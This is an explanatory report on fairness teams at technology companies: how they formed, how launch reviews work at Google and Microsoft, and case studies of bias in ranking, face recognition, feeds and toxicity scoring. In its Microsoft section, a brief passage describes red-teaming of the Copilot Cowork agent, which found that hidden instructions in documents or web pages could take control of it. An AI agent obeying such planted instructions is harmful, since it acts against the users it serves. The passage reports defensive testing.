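# Fairness teams inside technology companies: what they do, what influence they have and why their findings are set aside

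## What is a fairness team, and why did technology companies create them?

A fairness team is a group of employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce algorithmic bias in their own company's products. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well, or how favourably, an automated system treats different groups. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, gives the example of an advertising system that shows certain job or housing offers to white people but not to minorities. People who never see an offer are unlikely to notice that they were excluded, so someone with access to the system has to look for the bias.

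Fairness teams go by many names. Google called its team Ethical AI. Microsoft has a research group called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Twitter (now X) had META, for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, a name it chose before Facebook renamed itself Meta. Most such teams are part of what companies call responsible AI. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work, in which they include transparency, privacy, security, accessibility and safety as well as fairness. They started their search at 2018 because they judged that most technology companies began to engage actively with the subject that year. Research on the companies followed a little later. They found two studies from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

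### How a model comes to disadvantage a group

Engineers write conventional software as explicit rules, but in machine learning they supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a program, called the model, until its outputs fit the patterns in those examples. Hao describes a model that learns from past clicks that women click on advertisements for yoga leggings more often than men do, and then shows more of those advertisements to women. This does little harm with leggings, but the same procedure would show advertisements for well-paid engineering jobs to fewer women if fewer women had clicked on such advertisements before. Women who never see the advertisements can't click on them, so the next round of data would seem to confirm the pattern. This could happen without any employee intending it or knowing about it.

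Gaps in the training examples also cause problems. In 2017, Deborah Raji worked at Clarifai, a New York start-up that built image-recognition software. She scrolled through the faces the company was using to train its facial recognition and realised that more than 80 percent were white, and more than 70 percent of the white faces were male. She expected the product to work decently on white people but fail on people of colour, and probably on women (Metz, 2021, *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*).

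Clarifai was also building a filter for pornography. Its staff trained the filter on thousands of images from pornographic sites and thousands of harmless ones from stock-photo services. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, so skin colour helped to distinguish the two sets. As a result, the filter was learning to classify Black people as pornographic, although nobody had programmed it to use skin colour.

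Bias in crime records is harder to correct because the events they record are themselves skewed. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Kate Crawford, one of FATE's founders, gave the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. She argued that American police are far more likely to stop and arrest people of colour and people from poor communities, so these groups are overrepresented in the records. A model trained on arrests therefore partly reflects where the police have been looking, and gathering more records of the same kind would repeat the error on a larger scale. Crawford concluded that bias has no quick technical fix, and that engineers who build for courts or hospitals need to work alongside people who know those fields.

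Nor does it settle the matter to delete race or sex from the data. Hao reports that Facebook's advertising models could infer groups as narrow as women between 25 and 34 who liked pages about yoga. In 2019 the US housing department alleged that Facebook's algorithms were inferring protected attributes in this way and using them to decide who saw housing advertisements. (A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids certain kinds of discrimination.)

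### Who else does similar work

Content-moderation staff decide which posts break a platform's rules. A fairness team would check whether the software that flags those posts makes more mistakes with one group's posts than with another's. Companies keep the two jobs apart. When Twitter announced its responsible machine learning programme in April 2021, it named META as the lead and listed trust and safety, the usual industry name for moderation work, among several other departments taking part. Facebook used a separate term, "integrity", for its work on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation. Outsiders sometimes find this division odd. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran a start-up that advised firms on responsible AI and soon afterwards joined Twitter, told Hao she was surprised to see Facebook's team discuss fairness and leave out the problems the company was notorious for.

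Lawyers and compliance officers check whether a company obeys the law, while a fairness team may report a difference that breaks no law, such as a photo service working less well for some customers than for others.

Fairness teams deal with what a company's products do to the people who use them, unlike workforce diversity programmes, which cover hiring and promotion. Several founders of the teams thought the two issues were inseparable. In 2016 Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford, went to an AI conference of more than 5,500 people and counted six other Black attendees. She wrote afterwards that the people who create the technology are a big part of the system, and that if the field shut many people out, the technology would benefit a few and harm a great many. Metz similarly argues that Clarifai failed to see the skew in its data because mostly white men had chosen it. His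 explanation is plausible, but it rests on one employee's experience, which is weak evidence for the general idea.

Gebru's post also shows how fairness teams differ from teams that work on catastrophic AI risk, the danger that very capable systems escape human control or help someone cause mass casualties. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote. She was worried about groupthink and arrogance among the people building AI. Fairness teams mostly study products that are already in use or about to be, and harms that they can count today. Companies may still group both kinds of team under "responsible AI", because the term also covers safety.

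### The public failures of 2015 to 2018

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, opened Google's new photo service and found a folder labelled "gorillas" that held more than 80 pictures of a friend of his, who is Black. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Metz notes that the easiest repair was to remove "gorilla" as a category, which stopped the insult but did not make the model any better at recognising Black people.

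The following year, the news organisation ProPublica published a study of criminal risk scores. According to Hao, it showed that an algorithm, COMPAS, rated Black defendants as more likely to be rearrested than white defendants who had been arrested for the same or a more serious offence. This was more serious than a mislabelled photograph because a risk score can affect a person's liberty. The study became a standard reference for people entering the field. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later led Facebook's team, began reading the scientific literature on fairness after such studies appeared.

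Gender Shades, published in early 2018, tested technology companies' own services for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, including Microsoft's and IBM's. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the tests with Gebru after finding that a face-detection program could not track her face until she put on a white mask. The services were wrong about 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women Microsoft's error rate was about 21 percent and IBM's was 35 percent.

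The study was powerful because it split the results by group. Suppose 5 percent of the photographs in a company's own test show darker-skinned women, and the product is wrong on 35 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.05 × 35 + 0.95 × 1, or 2.7 percent. An engineer who looked only at that total would miss the much higher error rate for darker-skinned women.

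Companies reacted very differently. Clark (2021) recalls in *Import AI 250* that IBM acknowledged the problem and did technical work on it, and adds that such a response is rare. Microsoft's chief legal officer called for government regulation of facial recognition. Buolamwini and Raji ran a similar test on Amazon's service and reported that it mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, objected that the researchers had not used the service as its designers intended. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who by then led Google's team, answered in an open letter that 25 researchers signed. In June 2020, Amazon barred the police from using the technology for at least a year.

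A customer, a newsroom and a graduate student had started this work from outside the companies. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* that insiders have access to more data and can finish an audit before a product is released.

### The first teams

Companies staffed these teams largely from a young academic field. Academics had been discussing algorithmic bias for more than 20 years, according to Rakova and colleagues, but the subject reached the main machine-learning conferences only in the 2010s. Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) records a talk that company researcher Hanna Wallach gave at the 2014 NIPS conference. Crawford, Wallach and Fernando Diaz founded FATE at about that time, and in February 2018 it still had only four members. More than 450 people were expected in New York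 that month for FAT* (2018), the field's first peer-reviewed conference under that name. Crawford said interest had surged over the previous 18 months and attributed this to scale, since a discriminatory search-engine result could reach one or two billion users in a day.

At Google, employees started the Ethical AI team. It began in 2017, when two colleagues asked Mitchell, who had arrived from Microsoft in 2016, to become their manager, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018.

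Facebook created its team in response to a scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Users deleted the app and employees left in protest. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, then asked Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. It began in April with five people, who named it the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL.

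That autumn, thousands of Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual misconduct by executives. The Ethical AI team was already a year old, so the walkout, which concerned the workplace rather than algorithms, does not explain why Google created it. But in the same months, Gebru and Mitchell were pressing Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, about harassment and the treatment of women, so the team's relations with management were tense for reasons that had little to do with its research.

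Twitter formed its fairness team, META, later. Luca Belli was its co-founder and research lead, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Luca Belli*. Chowdhury joined as director in early 2021, when Twitter took on the staff of her start-up, as Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) reports.

Microsoft also set up a committee, Aether, to advise its leadership on AI and ethics. Horvitz's *Aether Committee* dates it to 2016, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* dates it to 2017. In 2019 Aether helped form a permanent Office of Responsible AI.

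| Company | Team | Founded | First leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | FATE | About 2015 | Kate Crawford, Hanna Wallach, Fernando Diaz (co-founders) | Microsoft Research |
| Microsoft | Aether (committee) | 2016 | Eric Horvitz, Brad Smith | Horvitz |
| Google | Ethical AI | 2017 | Margaret Mitchell | Bloomberg |
| Facebook (now Meta) | Society and AI Lab | April 2018 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Hao |
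| Twitter (now X) | META | By early 2021 | Luca Belli (co-founder) | Knight First Amendment Institute |

The fairness teams at IBM and LinkedIn are harder to trace to a single date and leader, but IBM's response to Gender Shades shows that it had people working on the problem by 2018.

### Stated and suspected motives

A Facebook spokesperson told Hao that the company had set up its team because that was "the right thing to do". Schroepfer said that Facebook creates a dedicated team when an area is important, urgent and ill-defined. Twitter said in its announcement that its models could affect hundreds of millions of tweets a day and could start to behave in ways their designers had not intended. It promised to use META's studies to build a better product, but warned that the results would not always lead to visible changes.

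Hao disputes Facebook's account. She argues that its leaders favoured work on bias, and made it the team's priority within months, because it helped ward off regulation that might slow the company's growth. Schroepfer did expect Congress to legislate on algorithmic discrimination, which fits her reading. Facebook denies that growth or the prospect of regulation was the reason. The timing shows at least that outside pressure mattered, but it doesn't rule out good intentions, and Hao herself became convinced that Quiñonero Candela took the work seriously.

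Alex Hanna, a researcher on Google's team, told Bloomberg that the team started because Mitchell pushed for it, not because Google was "feeling particularly magnanimous". If that is right, Google agreed to the team more than it sought one, and a team that exists because one employee argued for it may have few defenders higher up. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised META but described a similar weakness at Twitter, where nothing obliged the company to do such work and any executive or board member could easily make a case against it.

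Critics use the term "ethics washing" for a company keeping an ethics programme for its reputation without letting it affect decisions. Ellery Roberts Biddle described this to Hao as "We'll make up the terms and then we'll follow them." Rakova and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people who did this work in industry, give a less accusing account. Their interviewees most commonly said companies made decisions only in reaction to outside pressure. The interviewees had an interest in a stronger role for themselves, and Chowdhury was one of the paper's four authors. Still, the pattern has precedents in legal compliance, diversity and privacy, where companies also published principles, then created dedicated jobs, and then faced the question of whether the expense achieved anything beyond appearances.

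## What are the teams asked to do, and what can they decide?

Companies give fairness teams four main jobs: doing research, building measurement tools, advising product teams, and reviewing products against the company's principles. What a team can decide depends largely on which of these jobs it has and where it sits in the company.

### The four mandates

Researchers on Google's Ethical AI team could study questions that product managers had not asked and publish the answers, but product managers did not have to act on what they published. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company had published more than 500 papers on responsible innovation since 2018.

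Google's Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology team, which was growing to 200 people in 2021, supplied product teams with tools as well as research. Google's tools at the time included Fairness Indicators, which engineers use to evaluate a model, and MinDiff, which they use to reduce a gap they find. A tool can reach far more products than a small staff could examine by hand, but it helps only if the product team runs it and acts on the result.

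ProFair, short for "product fairness", was closer to a consultancy. Its staff tested Google's AI products for weaknesses and biases, with help from volunteers. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported 423 volunteers in 98 offices. Google lets employees spend a fifth of their working hours on such projects if their manager approves, so much of this testing depended on approval from managers who had other work to finish.

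Google's Responsible Innovation team did the fourth job, review. Google founded the team with about half a dozen full-time employees in 2018, when it published its AI Principles. The principles set out seven objectives, and the second was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". The reviewers therefore had to consider safety, privacy and several other matters alongside fairness.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They found that many teams moved between measuring harms, advising, auditing and building tools. Such a team might include a product manager, engineers and designers, but one interviewee said "we didn't have a product", so they had to find products to work on.

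### A launch review at Google

A launch review is a check on a product before its release. It may be optional or required, and its result may be advisory or binding. Google has described one small case involving its translation service from start to finish.

Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun. A program that translates a woman's biography into English one sentence at a time may therefore have to guess the pronoun and wrongly use "he". Researchers on the Translate team built a set of test passages from Wikipedia biographies to measure how often programs made this mistake.

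1. **Submission.** The researchers applied for a review themselves and also asked for fairness testing. Any team could request advice, according to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, and reviewers also looked at new research papers and product ideas as these came up.

2. **Assessment.** Reviewers worked out which principles applied, weighed the likely benefits and harms, and compared the case with earlier decisions, much as a court uses precedent. They could call on the company's specialists in fairness, privacy, security and human rights. Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* adds that they consulted employee resource groups, the staff networks for people who share a background, about cultural context. For the translation data, reviewers and testers asked why the researchers had chosen Wikipedia, whether men and women appeared equally often, and how well the names covered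 countries outside the West. The biographies came from 90 nations, but Wikipedia had fewer articles about non-binary people.

3. **Recommendation.** Reviewers could recommend technical tests, suggest changes or bring in outside advisers. Here they recommended a data card, a structured document that tells later users how the researchers had made and tested the data.

4. **Decision.** Reviewers decided whether the project should go ahead. This one did, and the researchers made the data public. Using it, they found that a newer kind of model, which takes the surrounding sentences into account, made 67 percent fewer gender errors than the older kind.

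5. **Escalation.** If a decision might affect several products, it went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives. The council also heard the hardest cases. Google called this escalation, and its account of the council did not specify whether a reviewer could appeal to it after a product team refused advice. A dispute that did get there would have come before executives who, in some cases, ran products themselves.

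This was an easy case because the researchers wanted the review and lost little by following the advice. It shows how the process worked when everyone cooperated, but not who would have won a disagreement.

Parts of Google also had their own committees. In the cloud business, which sells computing services to other companies, four senior executives reviewed proposed custom AI projects for customers. All four had to agree on a decision, so any one of them could hold up an approval or a refusal. They escalated cases when necessary.

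### Who had to ask for a review

In 2021 Google "encouraged" all employees to engage with the review process, but a separate council reviewed all projects for privacy concerns. Google wrote in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that product teams followed responsible AI practices "even if not in formal reviews", which implies that some products went without one. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the YouTube and Safe Search teams actively sought ethics reviews because they hear from customers when something goes wrong, but he called them exceptions (Tech Brew, *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022).

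One important exception to the voluntary rule came in 2021, when the executive council decided that Google should launch no large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, without a full review. By the end of 2023 the company was reviewing all generative AI projects, which produce text, images or other content. The number of reviews more than doubled that year to over 500, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* credits the Responsible Innovation team with reviewing over 500 projects, including the chatbot Bard, whose review was later disputed.

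The figure of five hundred reviews is hard to interpret without knowing how many products Google launched. These rules did not require most teams outside generative AI to ask for a review. A model that ranked advertisements or sorted photographs might never have been reviewed, even though it could cause the kinds of bias that led companies to set up fairness teams.

### Microsoft's Standard and its sensitive uses

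Microsoft relies more on written rules. Its Responsible AI Standard, first issued in 2019 and revised in 2022, sets out what employees must do when they build an AI system. The Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on the systems that need the closest attention. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a new version of the Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to write. The new version has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular situations, such as when a system acts on a user's behalf.

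For a generative AI product, an employee first answers a small set of factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign a level of risk and a list of requirements. A product also needs a closer check, called a Sensitive Use review, if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first would
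- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines the "restricted uses" that are off limits and updates them periodically, according to the company's answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Copilot Cowork went through a Sensitive Use review before its release in 2026. It is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as sending emails and managing a calendar. The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. They identified several risks, including harmful content, inaccurate results, and hidden instructions in a document or web page that could take control of the agent. Cowork's own developers then ran the tests and added safeguards, such as having the agent ask for approval before sending an email the user has not already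 approved. Microsoft released the product to a limited group in March and more widely in June.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI provided guidance and oversight, but the developers did most of the measuring and fixing. Above the Office is a Responsible AI Council led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The other members are corporate vice presidents from across the business. Microsoft says its oversight meetings are quarterly, which suits policy questions better than urgent disputes about a product about to launch.

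One advantage of a written trigger over an invitation is that a product team can't skip the review by showing no interest. But the process still starts with answers from people who want to launch the product. Microsoft says it has added quality control for this reason, to make sure assessments fit the product. The triggers are also more likely to catch high-stakes uses than small harms that affect many people. A tool that helps decide who gets a loan would probably qualify, while a photo service that works less well for darker-skinned customers might not.

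Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. Almost 30 percent of that year's cases involved systems built for particular customers. About a fifth of those systems were for healthcare and the life sciences and a tenth for financial services, fields where a biased system could do serious damage.

### Formal powers and informal influence

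On paper, reviewers at both companies can do more than advise.

| Power | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reviewers suggest changes and documentation | The Sensitive Uses team counsels product teams |
| Require a test | Testers attack major models and products before launch | The Standard requires a risk assessment |
| Delay | Since 2021, a large language model must wait for a full review | A sensitive use must wait for its review |
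| Block | Reviewers, a cloud committee or the executive council can turn a project down | A restricted use cannot go ahead |

Google's reviewers and executives have turned down some products, and Microsoft says it has declined to build or deploy certain applications, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports. But only particular reviewers, committees and rules can block a product, and most people who work on fairness have no such power. A researcher who finds a bias in a product that has already launched may have no procedure to use.

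Such employees have to rely on persuasion. Sixteen of the 26 people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed talked about cultivating relationships with product teams, often just to find out what those teams were planning. One of the first researchers on a new team said they relied on "folk knowledge" to learn which systems they should audit and which they couldn't audit yet. Another interviewee spent a lot of time looking for people willing to try an idea on their product. Those who agreed usually had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare, so the products that got attention weren't necessarily the ones that needed it most.

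A good reputation also helps fairness teams. Several teams ran workshops on fairness metrics or well-known failures at other companies, and some of these led to joint projects, though this work took time away from measuring and fixing bias. A public reputation may also give a researcher influence inside a company. Gebru was already known for Gender Shades when she joined Google, and managers who ignore a well-known researcher risk having the press report it.

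Finally, some teams have influence because an executive backs them. Facebook's team had this backing from the start because the chief technology officer had asked for the team. Executive backing can work faster than a formal review, but it can end when the executive leaves or loses interest.

The interviews are limited evidence because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals from other interviewees, and spoke to nobody from the product teams on the other side of these negotiations. A product manager might say that the fairness team's request in the same meeting came late and had no clear benefit. Still, the interviewees worked at companies of very different sizes, some with well-established programmes, so weak authority isn't just a problem for new teams.

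### Where a team sits

A fairness team may report to research, engineering, legal or public policy managers, and each arrangement has its own problems.

Fairness staff in a research division can usually publish and may see new models early, but they have to persuade engineers elsewhere in the company to use their work. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found academic work on fairness hard to apply, partly because much of it assumes that a company knows its users' race or sex.

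Some ethics teams work closer to the product, in the engineering groups that maintain a company's machine-learning infrastructure, the shared software that its engineers use to build models. If they add a bias check to that software, it can reach every engineer without the team having to negotiate each time. But their managers also have to keep products on schedule, and may be reluctant to add a check that slows everyone down.

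Legal and compliance departments have more authority, since product teams are used to obeying them. Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022, saying this would centralise governance across all its product areas. Placing fairness work there risks limiting it to what the law requires. Ahlawat and colleagues found that warnings about regulation persuaded product teams to make changes but were of little use for harms that no regulation covered.

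Public policy staff know what worries regulators, but they also lobby for the company and defend it in public, so a written finding that its product discriminates is awkward for them. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, for the division that handles lobbying and policy. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model. A few asked to transfer to research teams that were staying, and Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to inform the safety of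 its models and products. The dispute wasn't mainly about fairness, since the team's work included testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studying how chatbots affect people. The staff were also predicting harm from the move, not reporting harm that had already happened. But a fairness researcher would need the same access to developers to know what to test.

Companies must also choose between a central team, which serves the whole company from outside the product teams, and embedded staff, who work within one product team and report to its managers. Embedded staff know the product better and learn about plans earlier, when they are easier to change, but they may have to criticise work that their own manager wants to release. Central staff are freer to object and can apply one rule to many products, but they are often brought in late. One applied scientist told Ahlawat and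 colleagues that product teams had brought in their ethics team at a different stage each time, and had shared more with it on some projects than on others.

Large companies tend to use both a central team and people embedded in product groups. Microsoft has its central Office and "champions" in the product groups who help colleagues follow the Standard. Google had a central team alongside specialist committees for cloud services, health and hardware. Using both is probably better than using either alone, provided that an embedded employee who loses an argument can take it to the central team.

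### What is compulsory in 2026

Review before release is now routine for the most prominent AI products. Google says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its AI launches undergo expert review. A forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models, and central experts assess the risks of applications built on them.

Microsoft's compulsory reviews have grown too. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its reviews covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every release of Phi, its own family of models. In the following year it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. The Standard applies more widely, but central review before release concentrates on generative AI and sensitive uses. An older kind of system, such as one that predicts ad clicks, would get that review only if it met a sensitive-use criterion.

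Fairness is still part of these programmes, but it is less prominent than it was among the risks that the companies choose to describe. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* still lists it among the company's six AI principles, and Microsoft has added benchmarks, or standard tests, for the "fair representation of people". Its Copilot Cowork refuses to profile people by protected characteristics. In 2023 Google put unfair biases and stereotypes first in its list of the harms its reviewers assessed. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) highlighted safety tuning, security, privacy and tools for tracing where content came from. In 2026 Google named child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas for its content policies, and said that year's report focused in particular on AI agents and the risks of the most advanced models.

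These are public summaries, and both companies may run fairness tests that they don't mention, but their accounts of two similar products differ. In a 2022 review of its image generator Imagen, Google reported that the system tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It cited such biases among its reasons for not releasing the model. In 2026 Microsoft published a detailed account of how it had tested its own image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. Their developers identified violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks.

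## What kinds of bias do the teams find?

Company researchers have found five main kinds of bias:

- unequal allocation, when a system gives one group fewer chances of a job, a loan or a home
- worse service, when a product makes more mistakes for one group than for another
- unequal visibility, when a ranking or feed shows one group's posts to fewer people
- unequal moderation, when software that polices speech flags harmless posts about one group more often
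- demeaning or missing representation, when text or pictures repeat a stereotype about a group or leave the group out

These kinds of bias overlap. A list of job candidates is a ranking, for example, but it belongs under allocation because it affects who gets the job.

The causes also overlap. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who build AI systems and found that fairness problems often began with unbalanced, incomplete or badly labelled data. Even with good data, engineers can choose a poor target for a model to predict. Bias can also come from users' own behaviour, or from proxies, which are harmless-looking details that reveal a protected attribute.

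### Job candidates at LinkedIn

LinkedIn sells a search tool, Recruiter, that gives employers a ranked list of candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, tested whether the top of each list had the same mix of men and women as everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. Only 33 percent of searches passed.

They added software that re-ranks the candidates after the model scores them, without changing the model. It fills the list one place at a time. If one gender is about to fall below its share, the software picks that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't yet used up its share. If 60 percent of the qualified people are women, the first ten places will go to six women and four men.

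For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed the new lists to a random half of its Recruiter users and the old lists to the rest. Hundreds of thousands of people took part. With the new lists, 95 percent of searches passed. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and candidates accepted about as many, so LinkedIn gave the new lists to every Recruiter user.

The 33 percent figure makes the old lists look worse than they were. A list passed only if each gender stayed close to its share of the qualified people at every position. If half of those people are women, the first two names must be one man and one woman, and a random shuffle would fail that test half of the time. The average shortfall is a better guide. Among the top 100 candidates, the under-represented gender was typically about 23 percent below its share before the change and about 1 percent below it afterwards. Chance also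 accounts for some of that 23 percent, and the published averages do not show how often women were the under-represented gender.

A poorly chosen target is one likely cause. LinkedIn's engineers had tuned the model to predict a successful hire, but if recruiters in some field have preferred men, a model trained on their past hires will prefer men too. Proxies are another likely cause, and Geyik and colleagues gave them as one reason for correcting the finished list instead of trying to clean the data. They did not measure how much each cause contributed.

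The correction is limited because it takes the recruiter's criteria as given. If a recruiter insists on an unbroken career, the pool will probably include fewer mothers, and the list will reflect that pool. LinkedIn's test also counted messages, not hires.

### Faces and bodies in Sony's photographs

To run a test like Gender Shades on its own product, a company needs photographs of people whose age, ancestry and skin tone it knows. Most researchers have taken photographs from the web without permission and guessed those details. Seven well-known collections have since been withdrawn by their creators.

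Sony AI, a research arm of the Japanese electronics company, made its own collection of images and released it to the public. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people agreed to the use of their pictures, described themselves, and can withdraw at any time. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony spent nearly $308,500 on collecting images and about $450,000 on checking, legal services and a data platform, not counting the researchers' time, which is more than most product teams would spend to look for bias.

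The researchers used the collection, called FHIBE, to test widely used public models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

These tendencies don't hold for every product. Of two face-detection programs, RetinaFace did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, and MTCNN did worst on a group of men of European ancestry. A company therefore can't assume that its product has a bias found in another.

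FHIBE also records details such as hair, pose and lighting, so the researchers could look for causes more specific than "too few pictures of this group":

- RetinaFace found men's faces less reliably than women's partly because more of the men were bald.
- Programs that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because they struggled with grey or white facial hair.
- Programs that compare two faces were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more from picture to picture.

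The last of these suggests that a developer could fix the bias by training the program to cope with changes of hairstyle, rather than taking the usual step of collecting more photographs of women.

The choice of photographs can reverse a result. Software that finds people in a scene was more accurate for darker skin when tested on FHIBE, but more accurate for lighter skin when tested on FACET, another collection. Much of the difference seemed to come from pictures in which something hid part of the body. When Xiang and colleagues limited one model's results to pictures where most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone. If they had used a single collection that didn't record how much of the body was visible, they could easily have blamed skin colour for a problem with poses.

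### Politicians on Twitter

In 2016 Twitter began ranking posts by how relevant it expected each user to find them, instead of showing the newest first. It kept a random 1 percent of users on the old feed. Four years later, this gave its researchers a control group with nearly two million accounts active each day, which outsiders could not have built.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) asked whether ranking helped some parties more than others. Between April and August 2020, the researchers collected posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. They compared how many users saw each party's posts in the ranked feed and in the older chronological feed. An amplification of 100 percent means ranking doubled a party's reach.

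Ranking helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries, while in Germany there was no significant difference. In Canada it raised the Conservatives' reach by 167 percent and the Liberals' by 43 percent. In Britain it raised the Conservatives' reach by 176 percent and Labour's by 112 percent. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about social media.

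The researchers found no link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose ranking gives two politicians in a party a thousand extra readers each. The party gains two thousand readers if these are all different people, but only a thousand if both politicians gain the same ones.

Huszár and colleagues did not establish the cause. User feedback is a plausible one. The ranking drew on users' activity, so a party whose posts got more reactions would get more readers. But parties use Twitter differently, and the experiment could not separate a preference in the algorithm from a difference in how politicians wrote. The study probably understates the effect of ranking, because people in the control group saw posts that friends had passed on from the ranked feed.

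### Comments about gay people at Jigsaw

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, built a tool called Perspective to help websites moderate comments. It scores a comment between 0 and 1 for toxicity, roughly the chance that a reader would find the comment rude enough to leave the discussion. Jigsaw's staff listed some early failures in slides they showed at the Data Council conference. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

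According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already tested the model for bias and checked the labels people had given the training comments, but users discovered that harmless comments about identity got high scores. The model could learn this bias even if every label was right, because the problem was which comments the data contained.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced a text classifier's bias to an imbalance in a set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. People often used it as an insult, and the model was trained on too few ordinary uses to learn the difference.

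To measure the effect, the team wrote sentence patterns such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and filled the blank with about 50 identity words. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The team then added to the training data 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages that contained the affected words and were matched to the comments in length. The spread in false alarms between identity words fell by 29 percent, from 74.13 to 52.94 on the team's scale, and the model remained about as accurate overall. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, which is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause.

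Template sentences are simpler than what people write online, so Jigsaw repeated the test with 1.8 million real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reported that human raters had judged 28 percent of comments mentioning homosexuality to be toxic, against 8 percent of all comments. A newer version of Perspective, built with the repaired data, did better on short comments about most groups. It improved much less on longer comments and did not improve for groups such as Black and Asian people, for whom the team had added no extra examples.

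The harm from such a model also depends on how a website uses it. If a site deletes every comment above a certain score, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators check the highest-scoring comments first and publish them as they go, the same error could get comments about gay people published sooner than others.

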